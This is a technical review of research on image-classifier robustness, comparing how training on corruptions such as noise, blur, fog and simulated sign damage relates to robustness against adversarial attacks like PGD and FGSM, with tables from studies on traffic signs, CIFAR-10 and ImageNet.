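Irshad's group tested this kind of defence by adding AdvWT damage of varying strength to half of the training images, retraining the networks and then attacking them.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Average attempts per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Ordinary | 96.5 | 4.6 | 167 |
| Hybrid | With AdvWT damage | 98.0 | 50.7 | 377 |
| GTSRB-HQ | Ordinary | 99.6 | 1.3 | 32 |
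| GTSRB-HQ | With AdvWT damage | 99.6 | 36.4 | 389 |

The gain is large, but the attack still caused errors on about 49% of Hybrid images and 64% of GTSRB-HQ images. The defended networks were also trained on damage from the same generator that the attacker used, so damage from a different source might fool them more often. Clean accuracy didn't fall, and its rise on Hybrid amounts to about nine fewer errors in 604 images, which could be chance.

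Cleaning the picture before classification gave similar protection but reduced accuracy on unattacked images more. With two such methods, accuracy under attack was between 39% and 52% on Hybrid and about 48% on GTSRB-HQ. Accuracy on unattacked GTSRB-HQ images fell to 86.4% with one method and 90.0% with the other.

Training with AdvWT damage also raised accuracy on real damaged signs from 90.1% to 95.4%, eliminating a little over half of the errors. Training with ordinary simulated corruptions such as blur and snow, at five severity levels, raised it to 93.4%, eliminating a third of the errors.

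The group did not train a network on random damage from the same generator, so it is unclear whether the search produced the extra two points. The generator was trained on more than 2,000 photographs of damaged signs, while the simulated corruptions contained no information about real wear. Training on realistic damage without any search might have worked just as well, both on real signs and against the attack.

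### Random and searched training on general images

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) includes the missing comparison, using CIFAR-10 photographs. Wong and Kolter trained a generator on 12 common corruptions, such as fog and blur, at their highest severity. They then searched its output for pictures that fooled each classifier. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two sizes of search range.

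| Training images | Clean | Ordinary corruptions | Searched, medium range | Searched, large range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 95.2 | 67.0 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Original corruptions | 90.6 | 87.7 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random pictures from the generator | 94.5 | 90.5 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Searched pictures from the generator | 94.6 | 90.3 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

In the medium range, random images from the generator produced almost all of the gain, and searching for harmful ones added less than three points. In the large range, the search added 12 points. Training on the original corruptions helped much less than training on the generator's images, even though the generator was itself trained on those corruptions. (For the original corruptions in the medium range, the paper's text gives 17.8%, but its table gives 37.2%.) Training seems to protect best when its images closely match those available to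 the attacker.

Random training doesn't always work so well, even when the attacker has few options. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker choose only a rotation and a shift, so the search has just three numbers to vary. They compared training on random rotations and shifts with training on the worst of ten random choices for each image. These are the accuracies, in per cent, when the attacker searches a fine grid of rotations and shifts:

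| Images | Ordinary training | Random changes | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 26.0 | 95.8 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 58.9 | 69.2 |
| ImageNet | 31.4 | 32.9 | 52.8 |

Training on random rotations and shifts nearly solved the problem for digits but barely helped on ImageNet, where most of the improvement came from training on the worst of ten random changes. Good average accuracy did not indicate robustness to the search. The ImageNet network trained on random changes correctly classified 68.6% of randomly rotated and shifted images, more than twice its accuracy when the search chose the rotation and shift.

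Weather effects can also do more harm when they are optimised than when they are random. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), random snow and fog had little effect on ImageNet classifiers, while optimised versions made them misclassify images with high confidence. Light snow with optimised flakes did more harm than heavy random snow.

Traffic signs have simple printed shapes, like digits, which is a reason to expect training on random damage to help. In the AdvWT results, training on damage from the attacker's own generator prevented about half of the successful attacks on Hybrid and a third on GTSRB-HQ. This fits that expectation, but the training used searched damage, and no one has yet run the search against a sign classifier trained only on random wear.

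## Does training on corruptions protect against adversarial attacks?

PGD is a harder test of robustness transfer than AdvWT because its small pixel changes don't resemble the damage in the training images. On general photographs, training on corruptions has given networks little or no protection against pixel attacks, with the clearest gains when the attack is limited to very small changes. We found no experiment that measures the effect directly on traffic signs.

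### Ten corruptions and four attacks

The most direct test uses general photographs. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, sorted part of ImageNet into five groups (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish) of 10,000 images each. They trained six ResNet-18 networks: one on clean images, one with added corruptions and four with adversarial examples, each from a different attack. The network trained only on clean images classified 83% of clean images correctly. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with ResNet-50.

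The group started with 17 corruptions and dropped two, JPEG compression and rounding of pixel values, because they did almost no harm. They kept only one of three kinds of noise and one of four kinds of blur, because training on one kind of noise protected well against the other kinds, and the same was true of blur. That left Gaussian noise, defocus blur, interference patterns, a square patch, shifts, rotations, upside-down images, and changes in contrast, brightness and colour. For most of these, the strength ranged from the point where the ordinary network began to lose accuracy to the point where the damage disturbed a human viewer.

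Their robustness score is

robustness score = accuracy on altered images ÷ accuracy on clean images,

so 1 means no loss. Training on all ten corruptions raised the average score on those corruptions from 0.85 to 0.97. The group also trained networks on nine corruptions and tested them on the tenth. The gains were small: the score under Gaussian noise rose only from 0.81 to 0.83 when noise was the one left out.

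The four attacks were FGSM (the single-step attack), PGD, and a version of each that steers the network towards the class it gave the lowest probability. Each image got a random perturbation budget between 0.01 and 0.1 on a pixel scale of −1 to 1, which is about 1.3 to 12.8 brightness levels out of 255. The group computed the transferred attacks from the gradients of a different network, a VGG. The table shows robustness scores, with the PGD-trained network for comparison.

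| Attack | Ordinary | Corruption-trained | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct FGSM | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Direct FGSM, least likely class | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| Direct PGD | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Direct PGD, least likely class | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Transferred FGSM | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Transferred FGSM, least likely class | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Transferred PGD | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
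| Transferred PGD, least likely class | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Corruption training changed none of the scores by more than 0.02. Laugros and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training protects against corruptions, and concluded from both sets of results that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They suggest that the perturbations are too different for robustness to one to carry over to the other, since attacks are small changes tailored to the network, while ordinary damage can be severe and doesn't depend on the network.

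### What the strong attacks could not measure

Both networks scored almost zero under the direct attacks, so the corruption-trained network was clearly not secure. But the attacks were too strong to show whether it had become slightly harder to fool. In VISAT, the attack likewise fooled both networks on nearly every image.

Corruption training could have given some protection that the scores don't show, but the random budgets limit how much. If the group drew the budgets evenly from the range, the lowest tenth were between 1.3 and 2.4 levels. The corruption-trained network's PGD score of 0.01 means that it withstood about 1% of the attacks. Even if all of these were in the lowest tenth, about nine in ten attacks with those budgets still succeeded. Corruption training therefore gave almost no protection at 2 levels or more. But if it had tripled the change needed to fool the network, from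 0.3 to 0.9 levels, the scores would look the same, because every budget was larger than that.

Training on corruptions did not improve the network's scores under transferred attacks, although there was room for improvement. Its score under Gaussian noise rose from 0.81 to 0.96, but its score under transferred FGSM stayed at about 0.68. Transferred attacks are no substitute for direct attacks, but these results rule out the explanation that attacks transfer because their perturbations act as plain noise. If they did, a network trained on noise should have coped with them better.

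These results still do not justify calling robustness to corruptions and robustness to adversarial attacks independent. Only one of the ten corruptions in the training mix was noise, which is the one with the best theoretical reason to help against attacks.

### From noise errors to the nearest adversarial error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a network's mistakes under random noise and the adversarial errors near a clean image belong to the same region of misclassified images. An attack finds the nearest point in that region, while random noise sometimes moves an image into it by chance.

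The simplest case is a flat boundary between the images a classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Let d be the distance from a clean image to the boundary, measured by the L₂ norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel.

1. Only movement straight towards the boundary can cause an error. Movement parallel to it never crosses it.
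2. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the movement towards the boundary follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has.
3. The classifier makes an error when this movement exceeds d. The probability is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t.
4. Solving for the distance gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 levels out of 255, causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and 0.1 × 2.33 is about 0.23. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the typical length of the noise is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary therefore needs a change about 24 times shorter than the noise.

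A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over all 3,072 values, alters each value by only about one level. A person would not notice it, yet the same classifier correctly classifies 99% of visibly noisy copies.

### Why fewer noise errors add so little distance

The formula ties the two kinds of robustness together exactly, but the distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. These figures are for σ = 0.1 and a flat boundary:

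| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Average change per pixel value (levels out of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 2.2 |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.50 | 2.3 |

A tenfold cut in noise errors, from 1% to 0.1%, moves the boundary only a third farther away. Moving it to a distance of 0.5 requires an error rate of about 3 in 10 million. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 would succeed at any higher error rate, so a test at that budget would show no benefit from the earlier improvements.

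The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 is much larger still, since changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels produces a total change of length 1.74. If that change points straight at the boundary, the classifier is safe only when d exceeds 1.74. At σ = 0.1, such a classifier would make fewer than one error per 10⁶⁷ noisy images, which is too few for any test to measure.

In practice, noise training falls far short of this. Ford and colleagues trained one network with noise of σ = 0.15, and it read 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. They trained and tested another at σ = 0.1. For about 40% of the test images, it misread at least 0.1% of the noisy versions. If the boundary between correct and incorrect readings were flat, each of those images would be within a distance of 0.31 of one that the network misreads.

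Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford's group checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts. Adversarial errors are therefore about as near as we would expect from the noise errors, and we don't need a strange property of neural networks to explain them.

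The distance to the nearest error for a single image can still differ greatly from the formula's prediction. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, the ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicted a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246 from the original photograph, and an attack targeting that label found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

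A theorem explains why the link can fail in this direction. For any shape of error region, the median distance from a noisy copy of an image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the noise's standard deviation and μ is the error rate on noisy copies. A flat boundary reaches that limit. Frequent noise errors therefore guarantee that most noisy copies have errors nearby, but rare ones don't guarantee any minimum distance, because a thin spike of the error region can come very close to an image while occupying almost none of the space that the noise samples.

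Noise is therefore a better test for exposing weak defences than for certifying strong ones. Ford's group tested several published defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had seemed to stop attacks only because they made the gradients useless to an attacker. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The conference version of the paper, by Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019), recommends that other researchers measure their own defences' error in noise, which takes little computation.

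### What noise training did to other corruptions

Ford and colleagues also attacked their noise-trained networks using PGD with 100 steps. They report that noise training "moderately improves" adversarial robustness, though adversarial training did better. Noise training mostly raised the level of noise the networks could tolerate, while adversarial training mostly increased the distance to the nearest error. Some robustness did transfer, so Laugros's group went too far in calling corruption robustness and adversarial robustness independent. However, this evidence comes from Gaussian noise alone, and noise training did not improve robustness to every other corruption.

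The next table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, averaged over five severity levels. The noise level varied between training images, up to the maximum in the column heading.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise up to σ = 0.1 | Noise up to σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 91.8 | 84.6 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 89.0 | 81.2 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 71.5 | 51.8 |
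| Contrast | 92.2 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| All corruptions | 76.3 | 81.2 | 74.7 |

The milder noise training raised the overall average by 4.9 points, but accuracy under the most severe contrast loss fell from 85.7% to 19.4%. A network that has learned to ignore small random differences may also ignore the faint differences that remain in fog or at low contrast. That would be a serious fault in a classifier that has to read faded signs or signs in haze.

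Even the protection against noise was narrow. An ImageNet network trained on noise classified 57% of images correctly at the highest level of Gaussian noise. Saving the noisy images as JPEG files, a change that is hard to see, reduced this to 10%.

### Why the argument covers noise better than snow, dirt or fading

The derivation works because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, unlike snow, dirt and fading. Bleaching, for example, changes the red areas of a sign along one path, from red to pale pink. A classifier can label the sign correctly at every point on that path and still have a decision boundary just beside it.

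Suppose mud covers a fifth of a 32×32 colour image and changes each of the 614 values there by 100 levels. The length of this change is about 9.7, roughly 40 times the 0.23 in the earlier example. If the boundary is flat and the classifier still labels the muddy image correctly, this shows only that the part of the change pointing towards the boundary was shorter than d. If the mud moves the image parallel to the boundary, the classifier would be right whether d was 0.23 or 0.01. Corruption training may well make the boundary parallel to such changes, since making the classifier's output insensitive to mud is enough to reduce the training loss.

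Later work by the Grenoble group measured which corruptions do share robustness. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) compare the gain from training on the other corruption with the gain from training on the tested one:

overlap of A and B = ½ × (gain on B from training on A ÷ gain on B from training on B + gain on A from training on B ÷ gain on A from training on A).

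A negative result counts as zero. An overlap of 1 means that training on either corruption works as well as training on the other. In the 2019 results, for example, training on Gaussian noise raised the score under salt-and-pepper noise by 0.19, compared with 0.20 from training on salt-and-pepper noise itself. Training on salt-and-pepper noise raised the score under Gaussian noise by 0.18, compared with 0.17 from training on Gaussian noise itself, so the overlap is about 1.

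In the 2019 study, PGD training raised the score under direct PGD attack by 0.42, while corruption training raised it by 0.01. Corruption training therefore achieved about 2% of the gain from PGD training, though the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 4% because the published scores are rounded.

In the 2021 study, the different kinds of noise overlapped strongly, and so did the corruptions that damage fine texture, such as blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. The study's closest corruption to a patch of dirt or a sticker, a plain grey square covering 5% to 29% of the image, overlapped with none of the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions. DeepAugment, a training method that distorts images with a neural network, cut the average corruption error on noise, blur and pixelation from 81 to 59 but raised the error under the square from 63 to 72. Because robustness to noise didn't extend to the square,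 the link between noise and attacks is weak evidence of how training on dirt would affect robustness to attacks.

### Other tests on general images

Testing against attacks with small budgets can reveal gains that the 2019 study would have missed. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) trained ImageNet classifiers on images corrupted by image-to-image networks, searching for corruptions that harmed the classifier at that point in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better. Each row after the first names the network that made the corruptions.

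| Training | Clean | mCE | L∞ 1/255 | L∞ 2/255 | L₂ 0.5 | L₂ 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9 | 82.4 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| EDSR | 73.1 | 79.6 | 6.15 | 0.41 | 32.9 | 10.0 |
| VQ-VAE | 60.3 | 78.3 | 5.24 | 0.41 | 24.0 | 7.9 |
| U-Net | 70.6 | 83.5 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| CAE | 56.7 | 86.4 | 1.03 | 0.08 | 13.8 | 3.1 |

With EDSR, accuracy at an L₂ budget of 0.5 more than doubled. At an L∞ budget of 2/255, accuracy was still below 0.5%, so a study that used this as its smallest budget would have reported no transfer. The two methods that improved mCE also gained the most accuracy under attack, but four methods are too few to establish a pattern. Part of the gain may come from searching for harmful corruptions, which makes this training partly adversarial.

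In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) compared five methods that alter training images in ways that don't depend on the model. Like AugMix, PixMix blends several images. RandAugment applies operations from a fixed list, and StyleAug, like DeepAugment, uses a neural network to change an image's appearance. The table shows percentage error rates (lower is better) for corruptions and for a PGD attack with an L₂ budget. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with small images.

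| Training | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, attacked | Tiny ImageNet, corrupted | Tiny ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet, corrupted | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.5 | 77.7 | 74.6 | 57.9 | 69.4 | 76.2 |
| AugMix | 15.2 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 61.1 | 69.3 | 76.1 |
| RandAugment | 19.7 | 76.3 | 67.0 | 58.9 | 66.9 | 76.1 |
| PixMix | 10.6 | 65.2 | 61.5 | 63.6 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
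| DeepAugment | 31.9 | 91.1 | 62.5 | 52.9 | 56.7 | 75.4 |
| StyleAug | 30.5 | 91.1 | 79.3 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 87.7 |

PixMix had the lowest corruption error on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. It lowered the error under attack by 12.4 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 5.7 points on Tiny ImageNet. On ImageNet, DeepAugment lowered corruption error by 12.7 points and error under attack by less than one point. Under L∞-bounded attacks, every network on every dataset had an error above 98%, so those results can't be used to compare the methods.

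Yoo and Yoon attribute the gains to how often a method produces images very close to the original. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, about 10% of AugMix's images were within a distance of 0.5 of the original, compared with 0.01% of DeepAugment's. They prove that a network with zero loss on every small change around its training images has a flatter loss surface, and use this to derive a tighter limit on its error when the images change. The proof assumes that the method can produce every small change and that the network has zero loss on all of them. Gaussian noise can produce every small change, yet Ford's noise-trained networks still made many errors. AugMix's higher attack error on Tiny ImageNet also doesn't fit the theory.

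The CIFAR-10 gains might also shrink under a stronger attack, since Yoo and Yoon used only PGD. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), AutoAttack's creators tested it on 49 published defences, and all but one had lower accuracy than originally reported. The drop exceeded 10 points in 13 cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that FGSM and PGD usually led to the same conclusions as AutoAttack. In two set-ups, robustness improved under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, though the differences were not statistically significant.

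Two studies outside ordinary photography show that the best training for corruptions isn't necessarily the best for attacks. In *AGVBench* (2026), a benchmark for identifying people by their veins, methods that blend training images were the most consistent under corruption, while label smoothing, which changes the training labels rather than the images, did best under the FGSM and PGD attacks. Label smoothing can also weaken the gradients that both attacks follow, so this result needs to be checked with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

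*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) states that AugMix alone is not robust to adversarial examples. It describes a method that keeps AugMix's penalty for inconsistent answers but replaces one of the altered copies of each image with an adversarial example. On X-ray images, models trained this way were robust to both noise and attacks, but were less accurate under attack than models trained with adversarial training.

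### Tests on traffic signs

The closest test on signs trained networks with Gaussian noise and blur but didn't attack them directly. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) used this training as one of nine baselines for its own method, and tested the resulting networks against three physical attacks: an added shadow, a patch of light and printed RP2 stickers. The table shows how many points of accuracy this training added or removed.

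| Dataset | Network | Clean | Light | Shadow | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | −3.2 | −7.1 | −12.6 | −6.1 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-34 | −4.5 | +1.8 | −13.0 | −2.6 |
| GTSRB | Swin-T | −2.1 | +0.9 | −13.0 | −0.9 |
| GTSRB | ViT-B/16 | −6.5 | −14.5 | −23.3 | −2.9 |
| LISA | ResNet-18 | +0.4 | +1.6 | −0.8 | −3.7 |
| LISA | ResNet-34 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +0.8 | +4.8 |
| LISA | Swin-T | −2.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
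| LISA | ViT-B/16 | −0.2 | −21.6 | −23.2 | +0.7 |

Accuracy under attack fell in 15 of the 24 combinations. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of this drop. For ResNet-18 on GTSRB, the ratio of accuracy under the shadow attack to clean accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.53. The large losses under shadow may have the same cause as the poor results of Ford's noise-trained networks in fog and low contrast, since a shadow also lowers the contrast within a sign.

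The group made every attack image against one fixed network per dataset, then tested all the networks on the same images. The results therefore measure how well attacks transfer between networks, and don't show how well the networks would withstand PGD. The group leaves direct gradient attacks to future work. The ordinary ResNets also reached only 96% clean accuracy on GTSRB, where good networks exceed 99%, so longer training might change the comparison.

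Other recent studies attack sign classifiers without training any of them on corruptions. In *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025) used FGSM and PGD to attack a network that classifies 47 types of American sign. Its accuracy fell sharply as the allowed perturbation grew. They left defences to future work.

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) tested three GTSRB networks against FGSM and ten-step PGD, at budgets of 0.03 and 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are about 8 and 13 levels out of 255. FGSM at 0.03 lowered the accuracy of an undefended EfficientNetB0 only from 98.2% to 97.3%, and that of an undefended AlexNet from 94.3% to 93.0%. In the 2019 study by Laugros's group, FGSM with similar budgets left an ordinary network with 2% of its accuracy. The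 images and networks differ, but the size of the gap suggests that the sign attack was much weaker than its stated budget, perhaps because the program applied the perturbation on another pixel scale. A corruption-trained sign classifier would look secure under such an attack whether or not its training had helped, so any test of robustness transfer should first confirm that the attack defeats an ordinary network.

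## Does adversarial training protect against weather and other corruptions?

On general photographs, adversarial training can raise average accuracy on corrupted images if the perturbation budget is small, but it usually lowers accuracy in fog and at low contrast, whatever the budget. There is little direct evidence on traffic signs. Pixel adversarial training lowered accuracy in heavy rain on CURE-TSR, but the Lincoln Laboratory team tried only one budget, 8/255. The experiments on photographs suggest that this budget is too large to improve accuracy on corrupted images.

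### Three results that seem to disagree

Hendrycks and Dietterich reported an early success in 2019 with adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network on clean images and adversarial versions of them, and penalises it for scoring the two differently. They tested a ResNet-50 trained this way on Tiny ImageNet, using sequences of frames in which a picture changed slightly through noise, blur, snow or rotation. The network changed its answer between frames about 41% less often than it had before this training.

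That result measures how stable the network's predictions are under mild changes, not how accurate they are on badly damaged images. Other researchers had also broken the defence by then, so the network had little adversarial robustness to carry over.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found the opposite on ImageNet-C. They took two networks that other groups had adversarially trained against L∞ attacks and compared them with ordinary networks of the same depth. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severity levels.

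| Corruption | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 26.8 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 31.7 |
| Snow | 32.5 | 24.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
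| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| JPEG compression | 53.4 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 58.0 |
| All 15 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 |

Both networks lost about ten points on average. Fog and contrast account for nearly half of the ResNet-50's loss, and without them its average loss is about six points. An AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, which are single patterns designed to fool the network on many images, gained about a point overall (21.1% to 22.2%), but its accuracy in fog also dropped, from 18.1% to 4.3%.

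Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) pointed out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that earlier studies had used published networks without adjusting the budget. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of budgets and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. This table shows accuracy in per cent for L₂ budgets, where 0 means ordinary training.

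| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
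| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| All 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

The best budget on average, 0.1, changes each value by less than half a brightness level when spread evenly over a 32×32 colour image. Most of the corruptions change an image at least ten times as much, so the training helps against changes much larger than those the network trained on. L∞ budgets gave the same pattern, with accuracy of 82.7% at 1/255 but 73.8% at the usual 8/255, slightly below ordinary training.

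### What the budget, the dataset and the average explain

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can raise or lower average accuracy on corrupted images, depending on the perturbation budget. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to clean accuracy, which falls as the budget grows and eventually lowers corruption accuracy too. That fits the ImageNet results, where the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary one.

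None of the L₂ budgets in this table improved accuracy in fog or at low contrast, though. Accuracy on both was already lower at the smallest budget than without adversarial training, and it fell further with each increase. Based on this table, a developer who cares most about fog would not use adversarial training.

The benefit also depends on the dataset. Kireev's group repeated the search on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset with 224×224 images, using L∞ budgets from 0.01/255 to 4/255. Ordinary training reached 47.5% accuracy on the corrupted images, the best L∞ training 47.7% and the best L₂ training 48.4%. A well-chosen budget therefore avoided the large loss that Rusak and colleagues had found, but it produced almost none of the gain seen on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich had warned against generalising from 32×32 images because of this kind of mismatch. Some sign classifiers also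 use small images, but that alone is a weak reason to expect the CIFAR-10 gains on signs.

Whether a network looks robust can depend on how its results are averaged. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on 15 corruptions. It looks more robust than an ordinary network by average accuracy (81.0% compared with 77.3%), but less robust by mean corruption error (mCE), which was 108% with the ordinary network set at 100%.

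The two scores disagree because mCE divides each error by the ordinary network's error. These are three of the 15 corruptions:

| Corruption | Ordinary error (%) | Adversarial error (%) | Change in points | Corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 32.3 | 17.3 | −15.0 | 53 |
| Fog | 10.0 | 27.4 | +17.3 | 273 |
| Brightness | 5.1 | 13.0 | +7.9 | 255 |

In the plain average, the gain under shot noise outweighs the loss under brightness. In mCE, the loss under brightness counts more than three times as much as that gain, because the ordinary network made few errors on brightened images. The effect could be stronger on signs, where an ordinary classifier may misread less than 1% of brightened images. If adversarial training raised that error from 0.5% to 2%, the corruption error would be 400%, even though only 15 more images in every thousand would be misread.

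The gain found by Kireev's group doesn't depend on this choice. With their ordinary network as the reference, their figures give an mCE of about 79% for the network trained with an L₂ budget of 0.1, so the trained network is better than the ordinary one by both measures.

A score based on the drop from clean accuracy can mislead in the other direction. On ImageNet-C, the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy dropped by 36.0 points and the adversarially trained one's by only 31.4, even though the adversarially trained network made more mistakes on the corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues note the extreme case of a network that gives every image the same answer and so has no drop.

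### Rankings on RobustBench

RobustBench offers a wider comparison because it ranks networks separately for L∞ attacks, L₂ attacks and corruptions. In a 2021 analysis, Croce and colleagues tested its downloadable CIFAR-10 networks on images outside the threat type each was trained for. The collection had 39 networks trained for L∞ attacks, 17 for L₂ attacks and 7 for corruptions.

Networks that were more accurate under attack also tended to be more accurate on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarially trained networks usually beat an ordinary network on that benchmark, especially if they were trained against L₂ attacks. Kireev's group also got better results with L₂, reaching 79.4% accuracy with RobustBench's L₂ budget of 0.5, compared with 73.8% with its L∞ budget of 8/255.

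This doesn't mean that resistance to attack causes resistance to corruptions. Networks near the top of the L∞ ranking often had better clean accuracy too, and some trained on extra images. Both could help with corrupted images. The plain ResNet-18 gained nothing at 8/255, so extra data and larger networks may explain much of the L∞ leaders' gains. The ranking is reasonable for shortlisting CIFAR-10 networks, but it can't replace a corruption test, particularly for fog.

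Training with a large budget can also make a network too unsure of its correct answers. Croce's group found an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 21% on clean images for the L∞ networks, compared with 4% for an ordinary network, mostly because of this underconfidence. With the small L₂ budget of 0.1, ECE rose only from 2.9% to 3.7% on clean images and fell from 16.6% to 10.5% on corrupted ones. If a car ignores low-confidence answers, training its network with a large budget could make it ignore many signs that the network read correctly.

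### Fine detail and broad structure

Yin and colleagues explain the losses in fog by splitting images into wave patterns of different frequencies, which add up to the full image. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and form large shapes and shading, while high-frequency waves change from pixel to pixel and form fine texture. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies.

The group subtracted each clean image from its corrupted version and measured the frequencies in the difference. Noise contains much more high-frequency change than photographs do, and many kinds of blur remove fine detail. Fog and contrast mainly change low frequencies. For contrast, the reason is simple. If m is the image's average brightness and a share c of the contrast remains, then

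corrupted image = m + c(x − m), so change = −(1 − c)(x − m).

The change is the image minus its average, multiplied by a constant, so it has the same mix of frequencies as the photograph, mostly low ones.

According to this account, adversarial training teaches the network to rely less on high frequencies, where an ordinary network is easily disturbed. Damage to fine detail then matters less, and damage to broad structure matters more. Yin's group checked this in several ways:

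- They added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same total strength. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but made the network slightly worse at the lowest.
- They added random noise restricted to the lowest frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.
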